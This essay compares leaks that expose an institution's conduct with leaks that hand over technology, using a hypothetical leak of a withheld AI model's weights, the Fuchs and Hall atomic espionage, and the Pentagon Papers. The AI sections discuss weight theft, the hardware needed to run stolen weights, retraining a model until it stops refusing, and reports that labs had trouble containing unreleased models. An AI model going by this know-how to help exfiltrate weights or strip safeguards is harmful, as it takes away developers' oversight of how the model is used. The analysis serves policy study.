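# Exposing an Institution's Conduct or Handing Over Its Protected Technology: Two Kinds of Leak, from the Atomic Bomb to AI Model Weights

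## The difference between revealing conduct and releasing a capability

A leak is the release of confidential material by someone who was allowed to hold it but not to pass it on. Public argument about leaks mostly concerns what an institution did and whether people had a right to know. Some leaks also release the institution's technology, and then it matters what recipients can do with it.

The difference is easy to see at an AI company, where the same employee might be able to make either kind of leak. A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, might finish a model much stronger than anything it sells and decide to keep it for internal use. This is a withheld model, a term that also covers a model its developer gives to selected users but does not release generally. An employee who thinks the decision is wrong could tell a journalist that the model exists,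 what the company's own tests found and who decided to say nothing. People would then learn something about the company. She could also copy the file that holds the model and put it online, which would give the company's capability to anyone with enough computing power to run the model.

Something close to the conversation with the journalist has already happened. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios the accounts of more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two labs. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, which the companies had trouble containing in tests, and a debate over whether to keep releasing frontier models or even training them. Readers of the article learn a good deal about the two companies but cannot build anything with the information. The upload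 has fewer known precedents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, found no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a company's model file up to December 2025, although files have leaked through people who had legitimate copies.

### Definitions

A conduct disclosure reveals what an institution has done, decided or concealed, while a capability disclosure lets the recipient do or build what the institution can. In a mixed disclosure, the evidence of conduct also contains usable technical information. For example, an employee might prove that her company hid an alarming test result by releasing a log of its model breaking into a widely used program. The log would expose the concealment, but it would also show readers, line by line, how to break into the program.

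These definitions do not depend on whether a disclosure causes harm. A conduct disclosure can ruin a company that deserves it, and a capability disclosure can help people who mean well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits freely downloadable models with letting poorer institutions do research they could not have afforded otherwise, and with letting developers adapt models to minority languages.

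A conduct disclosure can also destroy a capability without passing it to anyone. If a newspaper reports that an intelligence agency reads a certain embassy's cables, its readers don't learn how to read them, but the embassy changes its codes and the agency loses access. Agencies call the people and techniques they rely on their "sources and methods", and many official complaints about leaks that transferred no capability come from the fear of losing them.

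### How much technical detail

Between "the company has a secret model" and the model itself there are several stopping places.

| What the leak conveys | A withheld AI model | An atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|
| That the thing exists | "The lab has trained a model it will not release." | "The Americans are building a uranium bomb." |
| What it can do | "It finds unknown flaws in common software." | "One bomb can destroy a city." |
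| How it works in outline | "They trained it mostly by trial and error on programming tasks." | "Explosives squeeze a plutonium core." |
| How to make it | The training code, the data and the settings | Dimensioned drawings and the process for making plutonium |
| The working thing | The model file | An assembled bomb |

A conduct disclosure can usually stop after the second row, and a capability disclosure generally starts at the fourth. The middle row is hard to place because the value of an outline depends on who hears it. A sentence about a better training method means nothing to most people but might save a rival lab months. Such knowledge of how to train or design a model better is called algorithmic insight, and an employee can pass it on in conversation without copying any file.

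The rows are not always cumulative either. Someone who has the model file has a working model but may not know how to make another.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classified these hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom added that merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone will try to copy it.

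A conduct disclosure always contains some technical information. Saying that a lab has a model with a certain ability tells every rival that the ability is within reach. How useful this is to rivals depends on what they already know, and in the case Mills reported, they knew a lot. An Anthropic mathematician had publicly presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, made with an unreleased version of the company's Claude model, so an anonymous employee who later confirmed that Anthropic had a strong model in-house revealed little.

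Bostrom's attention hazard may be the bigger worry. An adversary who learns that somebody is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and try harder to get it. Similarly, news that a lab is holding back an exceptional model could attract thieves. Talking to the journalist does carry this risk, though the thieves would still have to get past the lab's security.

Bostrom's category of data hazards fits the fourth row of the table well and the fifth row less well. Someone with a blueprint still has to build the weapon, and someone with a genetic sequence still has to make the organism, though the sequence is a step closer to the finished product. An AI model is also data, but it is already the finished product.

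### What model weights are

A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result into a prediction of what text comes next. The multiplications use a fixed set of stored values called the model weights, which are random before training. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text (or, later on, scores its attempts at tasks), adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a file of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

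The 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, show the scale involved. According to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, they come as 96 files totaling about 1.56 terabytes. That fits on one portable drive and takes about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Getting such files out of a frontier lab may be hard, since some labs have committed to guarding weights against insiders, but copying them after that is trivial.

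A stolen bomb design shows physicists how to arrange the explosives and the core, which saves them a lot of thinking and some failed experiments. They still have to find uranium, and then either enrich it in a huge plant or breed plutonium from it in reactors. That work takes years, requires an industry, and accounts for most of the expense.

Developers have paid most of the cost of an AI model by the time its weights are finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who has the finished weights avoids that expense. The American research organisation RAND called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work because they are the product of all its spending on data, algorithms and computing.

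The thief still needs hardware. Moonshot advises running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. 爱范儿 worked out that a hobbyist would need at least 25 Mac minis with the maximum memory to hold the file, and that even then the model might not run at a usable speed. Training requires many more chips than storing the weights. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from 腾讯科技, the technology news desk of the Chinese company Tencent, estimates that about seventy chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could in theory hold K3's weights in uncompressed form, while training the model takes more than a thousand. Most individuals could not obtain 64 chips, but a government or a medium-sized company easily could, and cloud providers rent them out.

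The software is not a major obstacle. The download page for K3's successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives one command to install the necessary program and one to start the model. Weights leaked from a closed lab might come without a program to run them, but writing one takes far less work than training the model.

A weights leak would still not give the recipient everything the developer has. Developers who publish weights usually keep back the training code and data, and a leaked file would not contain them either. The recipient would have the current model but not the method for making the next one. He could still train the model further, which is how Moonshot made K3.1 Pro. It announced on its product site, Kimi, that the new model was K3 with a much larger amount of further training.

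A leaked capability also loses value quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long downloadable models took to match the earlier scores of the best proprietary models. On December 3, 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If that gap holds, leaking the best model on the market would give the public something it would otherwise get in about three months. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, gives a much larger estimate, saying that an adversary who stole weights could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. That seems too high for a rival already near the front, but it could be right for a country with no serious lab of its own. Nobody outside the company can calculate the gap for a withheld model, because Raschka's comparison covers only models that outsiders can test.

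### Four questions for every case

One test is whether the leaker could have shown the wrong without the technical content. For a withheld model she nearly always could, since dates, test results and meeting minutes would be enough. Such evidence can be harder to verify. Mills's sources are anonymous and gave the public nothing to check, so readers have to trust them and the reporter. Sometimes the institution provides confirmation itself. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which more or less concedes that it has internal models. The weights are the best possible evidence that a model exists, but a demonstration in front of a journalist would also prove that, and the weights are poor evidence of what the company knew or decided. A leaker who insists on releasing the file probably wants to end the withholding rather than expose it.

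The effects of a leak depend partly on who receives the material. A reporter can read a document and print only half of it, whereas nobody decides what to withhold from the public once a file is uploaded. A leak to one foreign government gives that government an advantage and may stay secret for years, while a leak to everybody helps both defenders and attackers and is at least visible. Model weights could also go to a government testing institute on a guarded machine, which would disclose a capability but let very few people use it.

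Leaked technologies differ in what else a recipient needs to use them. A bomb design requires fissile material and factories, while model weights require dozens of chips. Algorithmic insights are useful chiefly to organisations that already have thousands of chips and the staff to train models on them, so leaking one to a rival lab could matter more than leaking it to everyone on the internet except rival labs. Using a software flaw may require only a laptop and some skill.

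Nobody can make the public forget what a leak revealed, but it is sometimes possible to take away the ability that a leak gave its recipient. A company can change a leaked password within the hour, and it can repair a software flaw, though it must then wait for customers to install the repair. Leaked weights can't be changed or repaired in this way, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for downloadable models, describes them as having "no undo button". Hosting sites can take the files down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual users, but determined users will find a copy that somebody saved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that downloadable models cross borders and permit misuse that nobody can monitor.

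A leak of model weights also takes away the developer's control over how the model is used. While a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can monitor what people ask of it, refuse some requests, ban users and fix a fault for everyone at once. Someone with the weights can retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Developers who plan to publish weights can prepare for this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which in one result in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* resisted such retraining ten times better than defences added later. They can also test how dangerous the model becomes after malicious retraining, as OpenAI did before its 2025 release. A model whose developer never meant to publish its weights may have had none of this preparation.

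### Motive is a separate matter

None of the four questions is about the leaker's motive. A principled insider is a person with authorised access who discloses for moral or political reasons and not mainly for money, revenge or career. Principled insiders have both exposed wrongdoing and handed over technology. Daniel Ellsberg gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam, because he thought the war was wrong. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall also acted from conviction when they told the Soviet Union how the atomic bomb worked.

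A bad motive doesn't change the kind of leak either. An employee who reports a fraud only to get back at her manager has still made a conduct disclosure, and the fraud is just as real. An idealist and a vandal who upload the same weights put the same file into circulation. Motive does matter a great deal in judging the person, and it bears on whether handing over technology can ever be justified. It also affects what might have changed the person's mind. Someone who leaks because secrecy seems wrong may be open to the argument that a smaller disclosure would do, whereas someone who leaks for money wants a buyer.

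## Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall pass on the atomic bomb, 1944 to 1949

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help. Both said later that they had at first meant only to let the Soviet Union know that the programme existed. Fuchs told his British interrogator in January 1950 that the Russians "wished to have more details and I agreed to supply them", according to the extract in the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*. Hall wrote in 1997 that he had contemplated "a brief encounter with a Soviet agent" and that with luck it might have ended there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999). By the autumn of 1945 the two men, neither of whom knew about the other, had given the Soviet Union the design of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

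Fuchs was a German communist who fled Hitler, settled in Britain and joined its bomb research in 1941. Hall was an American prodigy whom the Manhattan Project hired at 18, while he was still at Harvard.

### What they handed over

Fuchs began spying for the Soviet Union in Britain. Soviet files quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* date his recruitment to August 1941. When he came to New York with a team of British scientists at the end of 1943, he began meeting a new courier, the chemist Harry Gold. Fuchs worked there on gaseous diffusion, one way of separating the rare uranium-235 that a bomb needs from ordinary uranium. In March 1944 he gave Gold fifty pages in a single delivery.

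The Americans hadn't known in advance which uranium separation method would work best, so they built three plants, each using a different process. Diffusion turned out to be far superior. Congressional staff pointed out in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) that the Soviets could now skip many of the false leads. Victor Weisskopf, a colleague of Fuchs, also told FBI agents he thought Fuchs could have helped Soviet scientists most by telling them which lines of work to ignore.

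In August 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, where Hall had been working since January. The laboratory's main problem that summer was how to detonate plutonium. A bomb explodes when enough fissile material comes together fast enough. With uranium-235, firing one piece into another down a gun barrel is fast enough, but plutonium from a reactor tends to start reacting too early, so a gun would produce only a small explosion. The solution was implosion, in which a layer of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Making the squeeze even enough took some of the world's best physicists about a year, and they weren't sure it would work until they had tested a whole bomb.

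Anyone who learned the principle of implosion knew that plutonium would work in a bomb. The historians Haynes and Klehr (2017) point out in *Venona* that plutonium is much easier to make than bomb-grade uranium. Someone who also had the bomb's dimensions could start building one.

Hall seems to have passed on the principle first. In October 1944 he took leave to spend his 19th birthday with his family in New York, where he and his college roommate, Saville Sax, went looking for a Soviet agent. They found two, who were sceptical until Hall showed them convincing information about the project, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. Telling the Soviets only that the project existed was never likely to work, partly because a stranger who says there is a secret has to prove it, and the easiest way to do that is to reveal part of it.

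Late that year Hall described the implosion principle on a piece of paper, and Sax took it to their Soviet contact in New York. Hall supplied more details twice in 1945. The Associated Press' *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years* took this account from *Bombshell*, a 1997 book by the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who concluded that Hall was the first to divulge implosion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Through red-colored glasses* recounts that Lona Cohen, a later courier, carried bomb secrets across the country in a tissue box.

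Fuchs gave much more. He met Gold in Santa Fe in June and September 1945. In June, about six weeks before the first test, he handed over a written description of the plutonium bomb, with a sketch and the materials and dimensions of its main parts. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who had worked with him, spoke of a complete, detailed drawing in an interview held by the National Security Archive, but he was repeating what he had gathered from others. In September Fuchs added the rates at which the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium. The sketch was a clear capability disclosure, whereas the production rates were ordinary military intelligence. Moscow could use them to estimate how many bombs the Americans would soon have, but not to build one.

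Hall's information was useful to the Soviets even where Fuchs duplicated it, because a single source might have been mistaken or planted. Steve James, who directed a documentary about Hall, says in WEMU's *Steve James on his new film about a Manhattan Project scientist* (2023) that the Soviets knew they had genuine intelligence once both men had described implosion. Neither man could have known that he was confirming the other.

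David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, also gave Gold sketches of the bomb. But when a Soviet official in New York asked him for a formula about the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze the core evenly, he couldn't supply it. The Joint Committee ranked him the least effective of the spies it knew about. Greenglass could pass on only what he could understand and write down, a limit that would not apply to a clerk copying a file of model weights.

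After the war Fuchs became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. He kept supplying information, including ideas for a hydrogen bomb, until February or March 1949.

### Their reasons

In the part of his confession that the court heard, Fuchs said that he decided to inform Russia when he learned what the work was for. He had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and believed that the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to the death. This reasoning would have justified giving Moscow any weapon he knew about, because it didn't depend on a view about secrecy or atomic bombs. His confidence faded after the war, and at Harwell he became more selective about what he passed on. He came to regard revealing the design principle of the plutonium bomb as the worst thing he had done.

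Hall wrote in 1997 that he had worried about an American monopoly of atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. His wife Joan, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, recalled him telling her in 1947 that the United States might become a very reactionary power and use its monopoly to dictate to the rest of the world. Hall told CNN in 1998 that a monopoly could turn one nation into a menace like Nazi Germany. This is a general argument against letting one party alone control a decisive weapon, and people now make a version of it about AI.

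Both men fit the definition of a principled insider. When a Soviet officer gave Fuchs £200 in 1947, Fuchs returned half, saying he could not explain suddenly having so much money. Hall never renounced what he had done. He called his younger self "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself" but was "by no means ashamed of him".

Scott Simon asked James in an interview why a man with misgivings about the bomb didn't simply refuse to work on it. James answered that the Americans would have built it with or without a junior physicist. He also said that the Soviet Union would have got the bomb without any spying. If that is right, Hall and Fuchs changed only when the Soviets got the bomb, and any good or harm they did depends on how much sooner that was.

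### How much time the Soviet Union saved

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan with a force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. It was a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb, down to the outer shape. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but for the first test they used the design they knew had worked. The CIA had thought the first test would most likely come in mid-1953.

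Early estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet programme ranged from one year to ten. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, each thought Fuchs alone might have advanced it by a year. The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs and three others had advanced it by at least 18 months. William Laurence, a science writer at the *New York Times*, guessed at least three years and possibly ten. According to the FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover, Fuchs himself estimated several years.

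Later authors, unlike the committee, knew about Hall. Albright and Kunstel estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union two to five years. Haynes and Klehr wrote that it saved several years and substantially reduced the cost of building the weapons. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), his history of the Soviet programme, David Holloway thought that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one.

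The main argument for a low figure is that the supply of uranium determined when the bomb could be tested. A bomb needs a design and plutonium, which is made from uranium. Different teams can work on the two at once, so the test has to wait for whichever takes longer. If the plutonium will not be ready until 1949, a design finished in 1946 leads to a test in the same summer as one finished early in 1949.

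The Soviet Union had very little uranium in 1945. It seized more than a hundred tons of German uranium and had to open mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe before it could run a reactor large enough to make plutonium in quantity. That reactor started in June 1948 and took about a year to produce enough for one bomb, which the Soviets tested soon afterwards. While they waited for plutonium, Soviet designers therefore had roughly three years in which they could have worked out implosion themselves.

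This makes the committee's figure look weaker. Its staff reasoned that if the United States had known early in the war what Russia learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been 18 months further along. But the Americans had a rich supply of uranium from the Belgian Congo, so their estimate is weak evidence about a country short of ore.

The uranium argument probably rules out a saving of ten years and makes five hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Without the drawings, a Soviet team might have needed more than three years or failed at its first test. Knowing that plutonium would work also gave the planners reason to put their scarce uranium into reactors. Fuchs's information on diffusion can't have helped much with the 1949 bomb, which had a plutonium core. A saving of one to three years seems the best estimate.

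Even the least technical part of the leak, reports that Britain and America were working on a bomb, helped persuade the Soviet government to restart its own nuclear research during the war. But Stalin gave the work top priority only after Hiroshima, when everyone knew such a bomb was possible.

The Soviets still had Fuchs's information after he was caught. Officials worried that publishing it would help them further by correcting details his couriers might have garbled. In 1951 the British and American governments were still withholding his full confession and a separate interview about the technical information. The public had only the passage read in court, which deals with his motives and doubts, so the governments had disclosed his conduct without revealing the technical information he had passed on.

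### Colleagues who objected and kept the secret

Hall's worry was common at Los Alamos. The physicist Martin Deutsch told the FBI that almost every scientist there discussed the problems the bomb would create. Some argued that if Washington was not wise enough to inform the Russians, scientists should do it themselves. Deutsch could remember only Fuchs staying out of these conversations.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to share information with the Soviet Union. The Nation reports that the FBI monitored him for doing so. A president could have asked Stalin for something in return for the information, such as inspections, whereas a spy hands it over without conditions. On July 24, 1945, President Truman told Stalin that America had a new and far more destructive bomb. Stalin showed so little interest that Secretary of State James Byrnes concluded he had not grasped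 its importance. But Stalin already knew about the bomb, so the news had little bargaining value left.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that he had joined to deter a German bomb and left mainly because he learned that Germany had given up trying to make one. *The Nation* instead attributes his departure to the exclusion of the Soviets, and Rotblat did recall being shocked to hear Groves say that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Russians. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy, and he agreed not to discuss his reasons for leaving with his colleagues.

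In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the Franck Report to the War Department. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to international observers on a desert or barren island before any use against Japan. It also argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for long, because Soviet scientists knew enough to retrace the American steps within a few years, and that only international control could prevent an arms race. A panel of senior scientists that included Oppenheimer replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

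Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had signed the Franck Report, tried again in July, when he and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition moved slowly through the project's chain of command, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

By the end of the war, neither these people nor the spies had any results to show. In August 1945 the Soviet Union had the drawings but no plutonium. The government could reject Franck's advice if it thought him wrong, but it couldn't overrule Hall because it didn't know he had given the Soviet Union information about the bomb.

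None of the dissenters told a newspaper. While Germany was fighting, revealing even the project's existence was dangerous because it might have spurred the Germans on. This made conduct disclosure unusually hard to justify during the war. That risk mostly ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945, but Franck and Szilard still kept to official channels.

### Whether a balance of power prevented war

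The case for Hall is that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and for most of that time at least two hostile powers have had them. The Nation gives some of the credit to Hall and his brother, who designed American missiles. It cites declassified documents showing that in the late 1940s the United States had serious plans for a preemptive attack on the Soviet Union, using the hundreds of bombs it would have had by 1951.

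However, the spies can't be credited with most of the long peace. If the Soviet Union would have had its own bomb by about 1951 or 1952 anyway, the balance of power after that would have existed without them. Hall's defenders have to show that the early Soviet bomb prevented something terrible in the two or three years after 1949.

Military staffs plan for many wars that their governments never choose to fight. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and did not use it against the Soviet Union. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent supplies by air. The first Soviet test still left the two arsenals far from equal. By the usual estimates, the Americans had about 300 bombs at the end of 1950 and the Soviets about five, with no good way of delivering them to the United States. Five bombs might have made Washington fear for London or Paris, but a government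 determined to attack would have had strong reason to do so then, before the Soviet arsenal grew.

The early Soviet bomb may have made the Korean War more likely. Haynes and Klehr argue that Stalin became bolder once he knew that espionage would let him break the American monopoly quickly. In early 1950, a few months after the first Soviet test, he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South. The communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea probably influenced him too, so nobody can say how much the bomb contributed. The war is still hard to reconcile with the claim that the nuclear balance kept the peace.

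Hall could not have known any of this in October 1944, when he did not know whether the bomb would work or what sort of government America would have in five years. His fear of a postwar depression was reasonable, and many economists shared it. He was also right that a country with a monopoly might use the bomb, since the United States did so ten months later, although against an enemy it was already fighting. His grounds for trusting the Soviet Union were weaker. Stalin's show trials and his 1939 pact with Hitler were public knowledge, and Hall's argument about reactionary governments with terrible weapons applied to Moscow at least as well as to Washington.

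According to The Nation, Hall also expected an atomic standoff to lead both sides to ban the weapons, as countries had done with poison gas. Instead, the two sides built tens of thousands of them. Hall's decision may have turned out well, but in 1944 he made it on everyone else's behalf, based on a guess about two governments.

### Prison for Fuchs, decades of secrecy for Hall

American codebreakers exposed both men by decoding wartime Soviet cables in the Venona programme. NOVA (2002) reproduces a February 1944 cable about Fuchs and Gold. The British didn't want to use the decoded cables in court, and their own surveillance of Fuchs produced no evidence. According to the National Archives' summary of his security service file, he was convicted solely on his confession. On March 1, 1950, after a trial of less than 90 minutes, a judge sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum because the Soviet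 Union had been an ally when he spied for it. He served a little over nine years and then moved to East Germany, where he became deputy director of a nuclear research institute. An American court sentenced Gold to 30 years, and he served 16.

FBI agents questioned Hall and Sax in March 1951. Hall denied everything and walked out. He expected someone to handcuff him before he reached the lift, but nobody did. One of the agents, Robert McQueen, later said he was convinced of Hall's guilt but could never gather enough evidence to prosecute. The usual explanation for why Hall was not prosecuted is that a trial would have revealed the codebreaking. The Nation doubts this, because a Soviet spy had already told Moscow about the codebreaking. It suggests that the Air Force protected Hall to avoid losing his brother Edward, a leading missile engineer. The files offer some support for this but contain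 no order to drop the case.

Hall moved to Cambridge in England in 1962 and spent the rest of his career in biological research. The public learned of his spying only after the American government began releasing the decoded cables in 1995. The Washington Examiner's *OUTED FROM THE COLD* dates the first public account to a front-page *Washington Post* story in February 1996, more than 51 years after Hall went to New York. He died in 1999 without ever being charged. Historians did not publicly identify Oscar Seborer, an engineer who also spied at Los Alamos, until 2019, four years after he died in Moscow.

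## The Pentagon Papers, 1971

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked on Vietnam strategy at the Pentagon, spent more than a year looking for a member of Congress who would act on the Pentagon Papers, a Defense Department study of Vietnam policy from 1945 to 1967. Unlike the Los Alamos dissenters, he then went to a newspaper, leaking most of the study in 1971. The leak exposed how four presidents had behaved without giving readers information they could use to build anything.

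### What the study showed

Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the study in June 1967, after he had stopped believing in the war he had done so much to expand. Thirty-six analysts, including Ellsberg for a few months, produced 47 volumes containing about 7,000 pages of narrative and documents. They interviewed nobody, because the directors feared that President Johnson would hear of the project and cancel it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* (2007), the directors marked the result "Top Secret—Sensitive". They added "Sensitive", which was not an official classification, to signal that disclosure could cause embarrassment.

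*The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019) summarises the embarrassing conduct that the first articles revealed. The United States had carried out secret raids on North Vietnam for months before August 1964, when Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution authorising escalation. Officials had drafted the resolution before the North Vietnamese attacks that supposedly prompted it. By September they had decided that bombing the North would be necessary, while Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of restraint. In April 1965 he decided to use ground troops offensively and concealed the change from the public.

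The stated aim of the war was an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam. In March 1965 John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest aides, privately put percentages on the real aims. He assigned 70 percent to avoiding a humiliating American defeat, 20 percent to keeping territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to a better, freer life for the South Vietnamese.

Many people already suspected most of this. A *Washington Post* editorial conceded that the story was "not new in its essence", but said that nobody had had "such irrefutable documentation" before.

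### Looking for a senator, then a newspaper

Ellsberg had spent time in Vietnam as a civilian official and supported the war before he turned against it. In 1969 he read the whole study at RAND. On the night of October 1 he began taking it out in his briefcase in batches, returning each one in the morning. Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague, helped him copy it on a machine at a friend's advertising agency.

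Ellsberg gave nearly all of the papers to William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the war. In *Daniel Ellsberg's Efforts to Release the Pentagon Papers to Congress*, an extract from his memoir *Secrets*, Ellsberg recalls that Fulbright's aide worried that if the committee published classified papers, the executive branch might retaliate by no longer sending them to the Senate. Fulbright asked, "Isn't it after all only history?" Ellsberg answered that no single page mattered much, and that a reader needed perhaps a thousand pages to see the pattern of private pessimism, escalation and public deception recur over the years. This is a good argument for leaking in bulk, since readers could have taken a few memos as evidence of a brief lapse.

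The Constitution protects senators from being questioned outside Congress about what they say on the Senate floor. In January 1971, Senator George McGovern, who was running for president, agreed to read the study into the record, but he changed his mind within a week. Senator Charles Mathias, a Republican, wanted material about Nixon instead, so Ellsberg gave him about 500 pages of more recent documents. Mathias was still deciding what to do with them in June.

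Ellsberg preferred Congress partly because prosecutors might hesitate if a prominent senator defended him. More importantly, the Senate could hold hearings and call witnesses, which a newspaper can't do.

On March 2, 1971, Ellsberg told Neil Sheehan of the *New York Times* about the study in an all-night conversation. In another extract, *Daniel Ellsberg's Relations with Neil Sheehan*, he explains that he let Sheehan read it and take notes but not copy it. He feared that if a copy reached the newspaper before its editors had committed themselves, somebody there might tell the FBI, which could then seize the rest. Sheehan copied it anyway while Ellsberg was out of town. The Intercept (2023) dates Sheehan's triumphant call to his bureau chief to the night of March 23. When Ellsberg agreed in April to hand over a set, the *Times* already had a team working on the papers in a New York hotel.

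Ellsberg had told Sheehan that once he gave up a copy, he would have no control over it. He had in fact already lost control without knowing it. A leaker cannot make the recipient keep the conditions attached to a disclosure.

The *Times* began publishing on June 13. Its editors chose 134 documents and wrote their own summaries. Leslie Gelb, who had directed the study, estimated that the paper printed about five percent of it. When a court stopped the *Times*, Ellsberg went into hiding and supplied the *Washington Post* and then more than a dozen other papers. He also gave a set to Senator Mike Gravel, who read from it at a late-night subcommittee meeting where he was the only member present, as POV's *In Context* recounts. Beacon Press then published about 4,000 pages.

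### The volumes he held back

Ellsberg withheld four volumes from the newspapers. They ran to about 800 pages and covered thirteen sets of peace contacts between 1964 and 1968, many of them through foreign governments. In *Secret Papers and Stupid Wars*, published in The National Interest, the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar reports that Ellsberg said he did not want to jeopardise negotiations or give the government an excuse not to negotiate. He also did not want to be accused of harming them. Diplomats have reason to protect the go-betweens in such contacts, as intelligence agencies protect sources and methods, because go-betweens may refuse to help again once the public knows about them.

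Pillar doubts that publication would have done any harm, since the events were over. He also complains that the selection gave readers a biased picture, in which Johnson escalated the war and hardly tried to end it. That complaint is fair, because a leaker who decides what to leave out changes how readers understand the history, whatever his reasons.

Still, American and North Vietnamese negotiators were meeting in Paris in 1971, and Ellsberg could release the volumes later but could not take them back once they were out. Waiting also turned out to do little harm. Morton Halperin, who had supervised the study, obtained censored copies in the 1970s, and the historian George Herring published them in 1983. Prados (2011), in *National Archives (NARA) Releases Pentagon Papers!*, describes how he got the volumes fully declassified in 2003. The ones Ellsberg had leaked stayed officially secret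 for eight more years, until 2011.

### What the government had to prove

The Justice Department sued the *Times* on June 14 and the *Post* four days later, asking for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. The federal government had never obtained one against a newspaper. Two trial judges refused to extend the ban beyond a few days, the appeals courts disagreed, and the case reached the Supreme Court in less than two weeks.

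In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. Its unsigned opinion, barely a page long, held that any prior restraint carries a heavy presumption against its validity and that the government had not met its burden of justifying one. The opinion did not explain what would have met that burden. All nine justices wrote separately, so the answer has to come from their individual opinions.

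Hugo Black and William Douglas thought that no court could ever stop a newspaper from publishing news. William Brennan would let a court do so only on proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship already at sea. Potter Stewart was convinced that the government was right about some of the documents, but he voted against it because he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Byron White joined Stewart, though he was confident that publication would do substantial damage. Thurgood Marshall held that judges should not override Congress, which had twice refused to make this kind of publication illegal.

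This left a lot of room for future restraints. Brennan suggested that even in peacetime the government might be able to suppress information that would set off a nuclear holocaust. White and Stewart might have voted the other way if Congress had passed a narrow law allowing injunctions. Marshall listed the statutes on Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons and materials, among the laws Congress had already passed. In 1979 a judge distinguished these old Vietnam documents from a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

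Brennan and Stewart asked how surely and how soon a publication would cause harm. None of the justices asked whether it exposed conduct or handed over a capability. Brennan would have let a court suppress the sailing date of a troopship, although the date gives nobody the ability to build or operate a ship. A bomb design does hand over a capability, but it would be hard to suppress under a requirement of immediate damage because it may take years to hurt anyone. Douglas came nearest to the distinction when he remarked that the disputed material was "all history, not future events".

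The dissenters objected mainly to the rushed proceedings. Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed out that the *Times* had spent about three months with papers that the judges had to assess in days. Harry Blackmun warned that if publication led to the death of soldiers or a longer war, people would know whom to blame.

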